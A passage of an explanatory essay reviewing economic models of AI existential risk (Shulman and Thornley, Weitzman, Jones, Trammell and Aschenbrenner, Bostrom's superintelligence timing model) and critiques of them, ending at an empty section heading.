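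Shulman and Thornley propose a programme of vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
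| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |

The benefits exceed the costs even at the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate that the agencies recommend. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the $517 billion benefit to them would justify the programme by itself. Shulman and Thornley think the programme is more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

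The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points, or about 3% of the total they estimate for the decade. But if that total were ten times too high, the programme would have to remove about a third of the risk to break even. The superforecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would presumably consider Ord's 10% much too high. The calculation also treats all of Ord's 10% as a chance of mass death, although a permanent loss of human control need not kill anyone.

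The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on past events. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, so the measures would only have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

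Shulman and Thornley also use cost–benefit analysis to limit what governments may ask of their citizens. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people might pay scientists to abandon any research with a tiny existential risk, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. People might miss out on cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a government and that ordinary cost–benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as its policies would. They would still let a government build refuges if its citizens were willing to pay for them.

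### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The calculation works because it treats each death as a finite loss. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed what can happen without that limit. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much a society should give up today to have a little more in a future that might be disastrous.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose it is worth 100 times as much to someone who is ten times poorer, and 10,000 times as much to someone who is a hundred times poorer. Suppose also that a climate disaster has a 1% chance of cutting everyone's consumption to a tenth, a 0.1% chance of cutting it to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of cutting it to a thousandth, and so on. The expected value of having an extra dollar in those futures is then

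0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …,

which is infinite. The society should apparently give up almost everything it has to save that dollar. If each step were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the sum would be 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, which is only about 1.1. Weitzman thought that climate risks might resemble the first case because their probabilities may have a fat tail.

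The economist William Nordhaus gave the main reply, which is that the theorem holds only if two strong assumptions are both true: extreme losses remain fairly likely, and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't act as though the second were true, since they accept small risks of death for higher wages. If the harm from death is finite, the sum is finite too. Weitzman agreed that analysts would need some such limit, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where they set it. His theorem is a good reason to report how much a result changes with that choice, but not to spend everything on one danger.

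### How long to run a dangerous technology

Shulman and Thornley's programme would not slow technology much, so it does not force a choice between safety and progress. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models such a choice with a planner who decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI system. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone.

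For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society takes the whole gamble, and the survivors live at the new level of consumption forever. If consumption starts at c<sub>0</sub>, it ends at c = c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>, and the chance of survival is e<sup>−δT</sup>. The planner chooses T to maximise

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>),

where u is utility, a measure of how good a person's life is at a given level of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate do not affect the choice of T, because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

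To compare growth with extinction risk, Jones needs the value of a year of life. Official figures imply about $250,000 for an American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times its consumption, so the expected loss equals 6% of consumption in those years. The gain is larger, so the planner should run the AI.

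Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which is ten in this example. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be five, and the planner should never start because a year of life is already worth more than that.

### Why the curve of utility matters

How quickly life becomes more valuable depends on a parameter called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Jones uses a standard formula from economics,

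u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ is 1. He gives death a utility of zero. The constant ū sets how good life is by comparison, and he chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, ū is 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2.

| Consumption | Utility when γ = 1 | Utility when γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
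| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| A thousand times as much | 12.9 | 6.999 |

When γ is 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, though slowly. When γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption could raise utility only from 6 to 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

This difference explains Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

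| γ | Best running time | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The planner should then accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for consumption 55 times today's. Survivors' utility rises from 6 to 10, but expected utility rises only to 6.7 because the chance of survival is 67%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best running time is zero for all three values of γ.

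Jones says he made up the two yearly risks. The results are most useful for showing how much depends on δ and γ, and nobody knows either value well enough to settle the question. Economists can estimate γ from how people save and work, but those choices involve ordinary changes in income and are weak evidence about a 55-fold increase. A ceiling on utility might also rise as people invent new goods, such as antibiotics, which nobody could buy at any price in 1900.

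### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In his second model, Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that a planner should accept in return for permanent benefits from AI. The planner discounts the future. Without AI, the economy grows 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or brings a "singularity", which Jones defines as immediate infinite consumption. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

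| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly more attractive than 10% growth because both bring people close to the upper limit on utility. If γ is 1 or below, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, as would most people who reject fanaticism. At γ = 1.5, which some economists treat as a central estimate, his formula implies that the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to about 17% for infinite consumption.

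Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years can be as good as earlier ones, whereas the value of extra consumption levels off. If consumption stays the same, a planner facing a 1% discount rate and a 1% death rate values the future at 1/0.02 = 50 years' worth of utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7. A 25% chance of extinction brings it back to 50, so the planner would accept any risk up to 25% for longer lives alone.

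The effect is stronger when the planner cares more about the future. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, after accounting for deaths, the planner discounts the future at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI then counts for eleven times as much as the future without it, and the acceptable risk rises to about 91% when γ is 2 or 3. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the lower discount rate instead cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1% when γ is 2 and 0.9% when γ is 3, because there is more to lose.

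The 91% comes partly from treating lower death rates as permanently faster population growth. Jones addresses this with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and do not discount the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. That risk is still enormous, and many people would doubt that a larger population could compensate those who died as a result of taking it.

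Jones's planner must also choose between AI now and no AI ever, and without AI the death rate never improves. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in twenty years anyway, the acceptable risk in the simple calculation above falls from 25% to about 8%. The large figures therefore depend both on AI lengthening lives and on nothing else doing so.

### Growth without AI, and the choice to wait

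The first model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is off. If the economy grows by 2% a year anyway, the AI adds only eight percentage points, and extinction destroys a future that would have improved without it. When γ is 1.01, this background growth reduces the best running time from 37 years to 15. When γ is 2, the planner should never run the AI if the discount rate is below about 7%.

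A planner could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose waiting lowers the yearly risk by 10% a year, and AI would bring 30% growth. In the first published calculations, pausing was seldom worthwhile when utility was strongly curved. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had settled on local optima, which beat similar answers but might not be the best overall. In the corrected results, some pause was best in cases where the original results had favored no pause.

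A long pause can be valuable. For example, if γ is 2 and the discount rate is 2%, a planner who starts at once should run the AI for about 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 2.4%. After a twenty-year pause, the yearly risk would have fallen from 1% to 0.14%, and the planner could run the AI for nearly eight years at a total risk of about 1%. The option of using AI adds 1.2% to the value of the future without the pause and 2.1% with it, even after discounting for the delay.

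This depends on the pause producing safety research. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, waiting would only postpone the benefits, as in the example of a gene-edited mosquito held back for ten years without a trial.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on reducing its risk. He first notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the risk. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

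The best amount to spend on AI safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, about $13,000 per person per year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people already alive. If people also cared about one future generation the size of the present population, the best share would rise to 29.5%.

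Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove varied between none and all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations but zero in 33%, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the initial risk to 0.1% would be enough to bring the best level of spending to zero.

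Jones makes a good case that the stakes could justify spending far more than governments do now. His average is much less informative, because it depends on the ranges he chose. No one has evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and safety research might run out of skilled researchers long before it could use 8% of national income. The model also can't be used to decide whether to build the AI, since it assumes the AI will be built.

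### Faster growth as a way to become safer

In Jones's first model, switching the AI off makes society perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a perfectly safe alternative is the wrong comparison if dangerous technologies already exist. A world that stopped all progress today would still have nuclear weapons, and if there were any constant yearly chance of a war that killed everyone, such a war would eventually happen.

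A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology. Suppose humanity must spend 50 years at a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk and another 50 at a stage with a 0.2% risk, after which it is safe. Its chance of survival is about 86%. If all technology advances twice as fast, it spends 25 years at each stage, and the chance rises to 93%. If it stops at the first stage, it is certain to die out eventually. Faster progress can therefore raise the yearly risk for a while and still reduce the total risk.

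The example assumes that humanity will reach safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. A poor society uses every productive technology it can, even dangerous ones. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety and bans more of the dangerous methods. Risk can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

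In their model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety. Consumption is Ax, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is proportional to

A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>.

The exponent α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much safety effort reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology without extra safety effort doubles the risk. But if society keeps its consumption the same and puts all the gains into safety, x halves, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)<sup>2</sup> = 1/2.

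Long-term survival in this model requires two conditions. First, β must be greater than α, so that people can buy safety faster than technology creates danger. If β were smaller, they could reduce the risk only by giving up more and more of their existing consumption. Second, γ must be greater than 1. Otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption too highly for the risk to fall fast enough. A high γ makes growth safer here because it leads people to spend the proceeds on protection, whereas in Jones's model it makes a planner reluctant to use AI.

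Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the result with γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing at 2% a year. They set the current risk at 0.1% a year, the figure from the Stern Review. In this example, the risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

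In this example, once people start paying for safety, consumption growth slows in the long run to 0.8% a year, because they give up the rest of the 2% to reduce the risk. Someone who uses the model to argue for faster growth and against regulation leaves out this sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point and say their argument does not support objections to regulating risky technologies.

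### When faster growth would not help

The argument changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a transition risk, and Ord's example of a weapon that ends humanity soon after its invention is one. If each laboratory experiment has a fixed chance of destroying the world, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, going faster can increase the total risk. Good policy may offset this, because a safety measure such as monitoring wastewater can protect against many experiments at once.

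AI could pose both recurring and one-time risks. Terrorists might misuse powerful systems in any year until someone finds a defence. The danger from the first superintelligent system may come only once, and building it sooner would leave less time to prepare.

Like Ord's burst of progress, the argument assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. In that example, humanity can survive if technology advances slowly, but faster growth makes catastrophe certain.

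These models' most doubtful assumption is that governments respond well to risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far too little on safety even if only the benefits to people now alive are counted, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this as evidence that actual policy is far from the best. Growth will still help if richer governments eventually spend much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could prevent this. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* explains that a country that fears conquest may develop dangerous weapons however rich its people are, since wealth does not make its rivals less threatening.

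Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model because it made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks come from technology, as Harris explains. The newer model addresses this by letting technology raise the risk directly. It still assumes that β exceeds α, and no one has measured either for engineered pathogens or AI.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety. Without better estimates of the risks, the model cannot be used to determine whether the world is above or below that rate.

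### Who takes the gamble, and who can stop it

In these models, a single planner or a typical person decides for everyone. Real people would disagree even if they had the same attitude to risk. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2, 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the best choice for an average American is never to run the AI. For someone who consumes half as much, the best choice is to run it for a little over five years, because they have more to gain from extra money. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take such gambles, but nothing in the model ensures that they would receive any of the gains.

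Companies have a different reason to take too much risk. Suppose a company could earn $100 billion from a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. At $7 million per life, the expected loss to Americans alone is $231 billion, but the company's owners would bear only a tiny part of it. Because AI companies' choices affect so many other people, Jones thinks the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

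The planner in his first model can also switch the AI off at exactly the right time. In practice, several companies and governments would have to stop together, and a country might refuse if continuing would let it catch up with its rivals. A system that had made consumption 55 times higher would also be hard to give up. If nobody can stop after 4.5 years, the planner should compare never starting the AI with running it indefinitely, which ends in extinction at a constant 1% yearly risk.

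The models differ in how they count future people. Jones's main estimate of safety spending leaves them out. His second model of AI includes them, but at its usual discount rate of 2% a year, anything that happens a thousand years from now has about two billionths of the weight it would have today, so Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would hardly affect the answer. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and would therefore accept less risk than his figures suggest. Parfit's argument about the gap between a war that kills 99% of people and extinction is a reason to agree with them.

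*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a goal expressed only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. Jones's planner would see nothing wrong with a world in which machines made every important decision, as long as people lived for 200 years and could buy whatever they wanted.

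## What delay costs people now alive

Jones's planner would accept much more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Someone alive today who will otherwise die of old age might reason the same way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when such people should want superintelligence to arrive, if it might either kill everyone or let them live for centuries.

In the working paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that his models do not settle what would be best overall.

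About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of a world of eight billion. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would lose as many existing lives as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 15 months. Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* and put the acceptable delay at over 10 million years.

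### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a daily risk of a fatal heart attack that keeps growing. An operation might kill them at once or give them many healthy years. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first. Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom prefers the surgery comparison because people will still die if they decline to build superintelligence, whereas someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed.

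Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. This is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity. People who die of heart disease may leave children behind, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, humanity would end.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate forever would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

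If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

For the general case, let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly chance of death before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> the chance after a successful one. Let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy is 1/m, so an ordinary life is worth q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub> and a life after a successful launch is worth q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better when

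x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>).

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%.

These limits are break-even points for average life expectancy. At a risk of 96%, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but everyone would die immediately in 24 cases out of 25. Few people would take that gamble with their own lives. The comparison also covers only launching today or never, although people could launch later.

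### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting lets researchers lower the risk of launching the system by a fixed percentage, but people go on dying in the meantime. He assumes that everyone has a 2.5% (1/40) chance of dying each year before the launch.

Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a person a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If the launch is delayed a year, the person has a 97.5% chance of surviving the wait and the risk falls to 45%. Their overall chance is then 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54%, so waiting is better. If the risk had already fallen to 10%, launching would give a 90% chance and waiting another year about 89%, so launching would be better.

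The exact rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The table gives this launch point and the best waiting time for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
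| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to wait longer. When it is slow, people die during the wait while the launch becomes only slightly safer. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

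Waiting can greatly increase the life expectancy of people now alive. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, even though a fifth of the people in the model die before the launch.

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its 2.5% annual death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion, more than three times the actual number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a constant rate that gives the right life expectancy puts too many deaths in the first few years. If the rate stayed at 0.8% during the wait, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of today's population will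 rise as it ages.

### Discounting, quality of life and extra years

Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, expect life to improve, or value their tenth century of life less than their first. Each row below adds one of these assumptions to the row above. The waiting times are for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
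|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the gain is far in the future. At 3% a year, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 years of life today, and one that lasts 1,400 years on average is worth about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, so people should risk less to get it.

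If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead become a reason to hurry, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for it. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait while the risk was above about 34% and falling by 10% a year, since a safer launch would make them more likely to reach that life.

Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with a curve on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and the curve also implies that they would refuse. But without discounting, it implies that a person with 40 years left would accept an even chance of either immediate death or a little over 100 more years of life, which many people would also refuse. The curve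 comes from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans, and those studies are weak evidence about how anyone would value living for centuries.

### The old, the sick and the young

The best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. If the risk is falling by 10% a year, someone with five years to live who cares only about their own life expectancy should want a launch once the risk is below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so waiting another year hardly lowers her chance of survival.

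People who are poor or unhappy also have more to gain from a better life. Many ethical theories hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that giving this kind of priority to the old, the sick and the poor would make an earlier launch best. People in poor countries have a lower remaining life expectancy on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth is not a reason for them to wait.

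Bostrom doubts the objection that young people have the strongest claim because they have had the least life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to him that the child should have a stronger claim merely for having lived less.

Bostrom takes more seriously the view that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little. On this view, the young would have much to lose from an early launch of superintelligence, and longer delays would be best. Bostrom thinks people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent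 health.

The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time. It also suggests that sick people may be less willing to gamble than Bostrom's argument assumes, because these patients would give up hardly any of their remaining time for better health.

### Move quickly, then pause

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases because safety research might progress faster once researchers can study the system they intend to launch. In the first phase, nobody can yet build AGI. In the second, developers can build it but have not deployed it widely. They can test the real system and use it to help with safety research, so he expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress once they have solved the easier problems.

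In one of his scenarios, the capability already exists and carries a 50% risk. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, to about 35%; at 25% a year for the next year, to about 26%; at 5% a year for another five years, to about 20%; and at 2% a year after that. The best plan is to launch after a pause of 1.3 years, with a 26% chance that everyone dies.

Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. The case for a brief pause therefore depends on rapid progress ending soon. If researchers continued to make rapid progress for ten years, a longer pause could be worthwhile.

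The burst of safety progress is also a reason to reach AGI sooner. In another scenario, AGI is ten years away, and safety work would meanwhile lower a 50% risk by 5% a year. If people waited the ten years and then paused for 1.3 years, the risk at launch would be about 16%. If they could reach AGI immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so and launch after the same pause, accepting a 26% risk to get the benefits ten years sooner.

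Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that hurrying towards AGI would not make the later safety work harder. Developers who had raced one another for years might have less time and less inclination to stop for 1.3 years at the end.

Developers could adjust the length of the pause as they test the system. Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly.

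The tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at separating tolerable ones from good ones. If a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 20% risk, passing one test raises the probability that it has the lower risk from 50% to only 53%. Testing also helps only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Work may move to less careful developers, to secret programmes or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while governments ban the training of large systems, so that AI advances suddenly when the ban ends. Enforcing a ban could also require a powerful system of control, which might push governments towards totalitarianism.

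A temporary pause might become permanent, because each time a launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone is rational. If decision-makers are usually healthy and not very old, each new group could have its own reasons for another delay, while older and sicker people die.

He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but a lead of a few months allows only a short one. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt military projects. An international ban could cover those projects too, but with a greater risk that it would never end.

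These are plausible dangers, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is. He mentions only a couple of good side effects, such as more money for safety research. Racing has dangers of its own, including pressure to skip tests. Someone choosing between a pause and a race would need to compare the dangers of each.

### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom's models count only people now alive, excluding the future generations Häggström cares about. He also objects that the models consider mainly how long and how well those now alive will live, rather than what they want.

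He also complains that the recommendation can be to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work makes no progress. If the risk started at 95% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 15 years.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. An old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while a young person might prefer an earlier one to save their parents. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. But grandparents and grandchildren may all want humanity to continue after they die, and no concern that favors an earlier launch cancels that wish.

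Giving even modest weight to the wish for humanity to survive justifies a considerably longer wait. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years maximises life expectancy, with a 19% risk at launch. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer, but not forever, because other dangers continue during the delay. If those dangers carry a 0.1% existential risk each year, and a successful launch would end them, the best time to launch is when the AI risk falls below about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom attributes to D. Binder (2021), uses a similar trade-off and finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be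 a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept higher ones. Spreading safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce existential risk, since some actors would respond by launching sooner.

Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if those now alive lived happy lives.

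Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave debts for later generations. This is good evidence that people give the future less weight than the present, but not that they give it none. Even a little weight is enough to matter, as the 20-year wait illustrates.

Häggström also objects to how Bostrom presents the argument. He fears that readers will take the calculations as advice to hurry, and that Bostrom will answer any criticism by saying he was only exploring one view. In the discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it might be one part of a more complex position. Philosophers often explore views they do not hold, but Häggström's worry is reasonable because the abstract states that superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette" without adding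 that this depends on whose lives count.

### How much depends on longer lives

The conclusion also depends on superintelligence being able to stop ageing, though the exact figure of 1,400 years hardly matters for timing. Suppose the risk fell by 10% a year. If people could live forever, the risk level at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that level would fall to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be about 11 years instead of eight months.

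Suppose instead that a successful launch has only a 10% chance of leading to the longer life, and that people would otherwise live as long as they do now. After a successful launch, people would then live another 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years on average, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching is still 77%. But with a 3% discount rate, it is only about 7%. So someone who doubts that superintelligence would stop ageing, and who discounts the future, has little reason to accept a high risk for longer life alone.

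Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would make longer delays attractive. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years. The additional deaths would be comparable to those from a wait of less than ten years today. But he treats this as a separate scenario and never estimates how likely it is. A full comparison would also include what narrower medical AI could achieve while developers held back more general systems.

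Bostrom notes that a misaligned system, one that does not share human goals, might leave some people alive, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. But the survivors might live under permanent oppression or in great pain, and counting only their years would make this outcome a success. Bostrom also weights years by quality, but his weights are positive, so his formulas cannot represent a life worse than death.

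### A gamble nobody has agreed to

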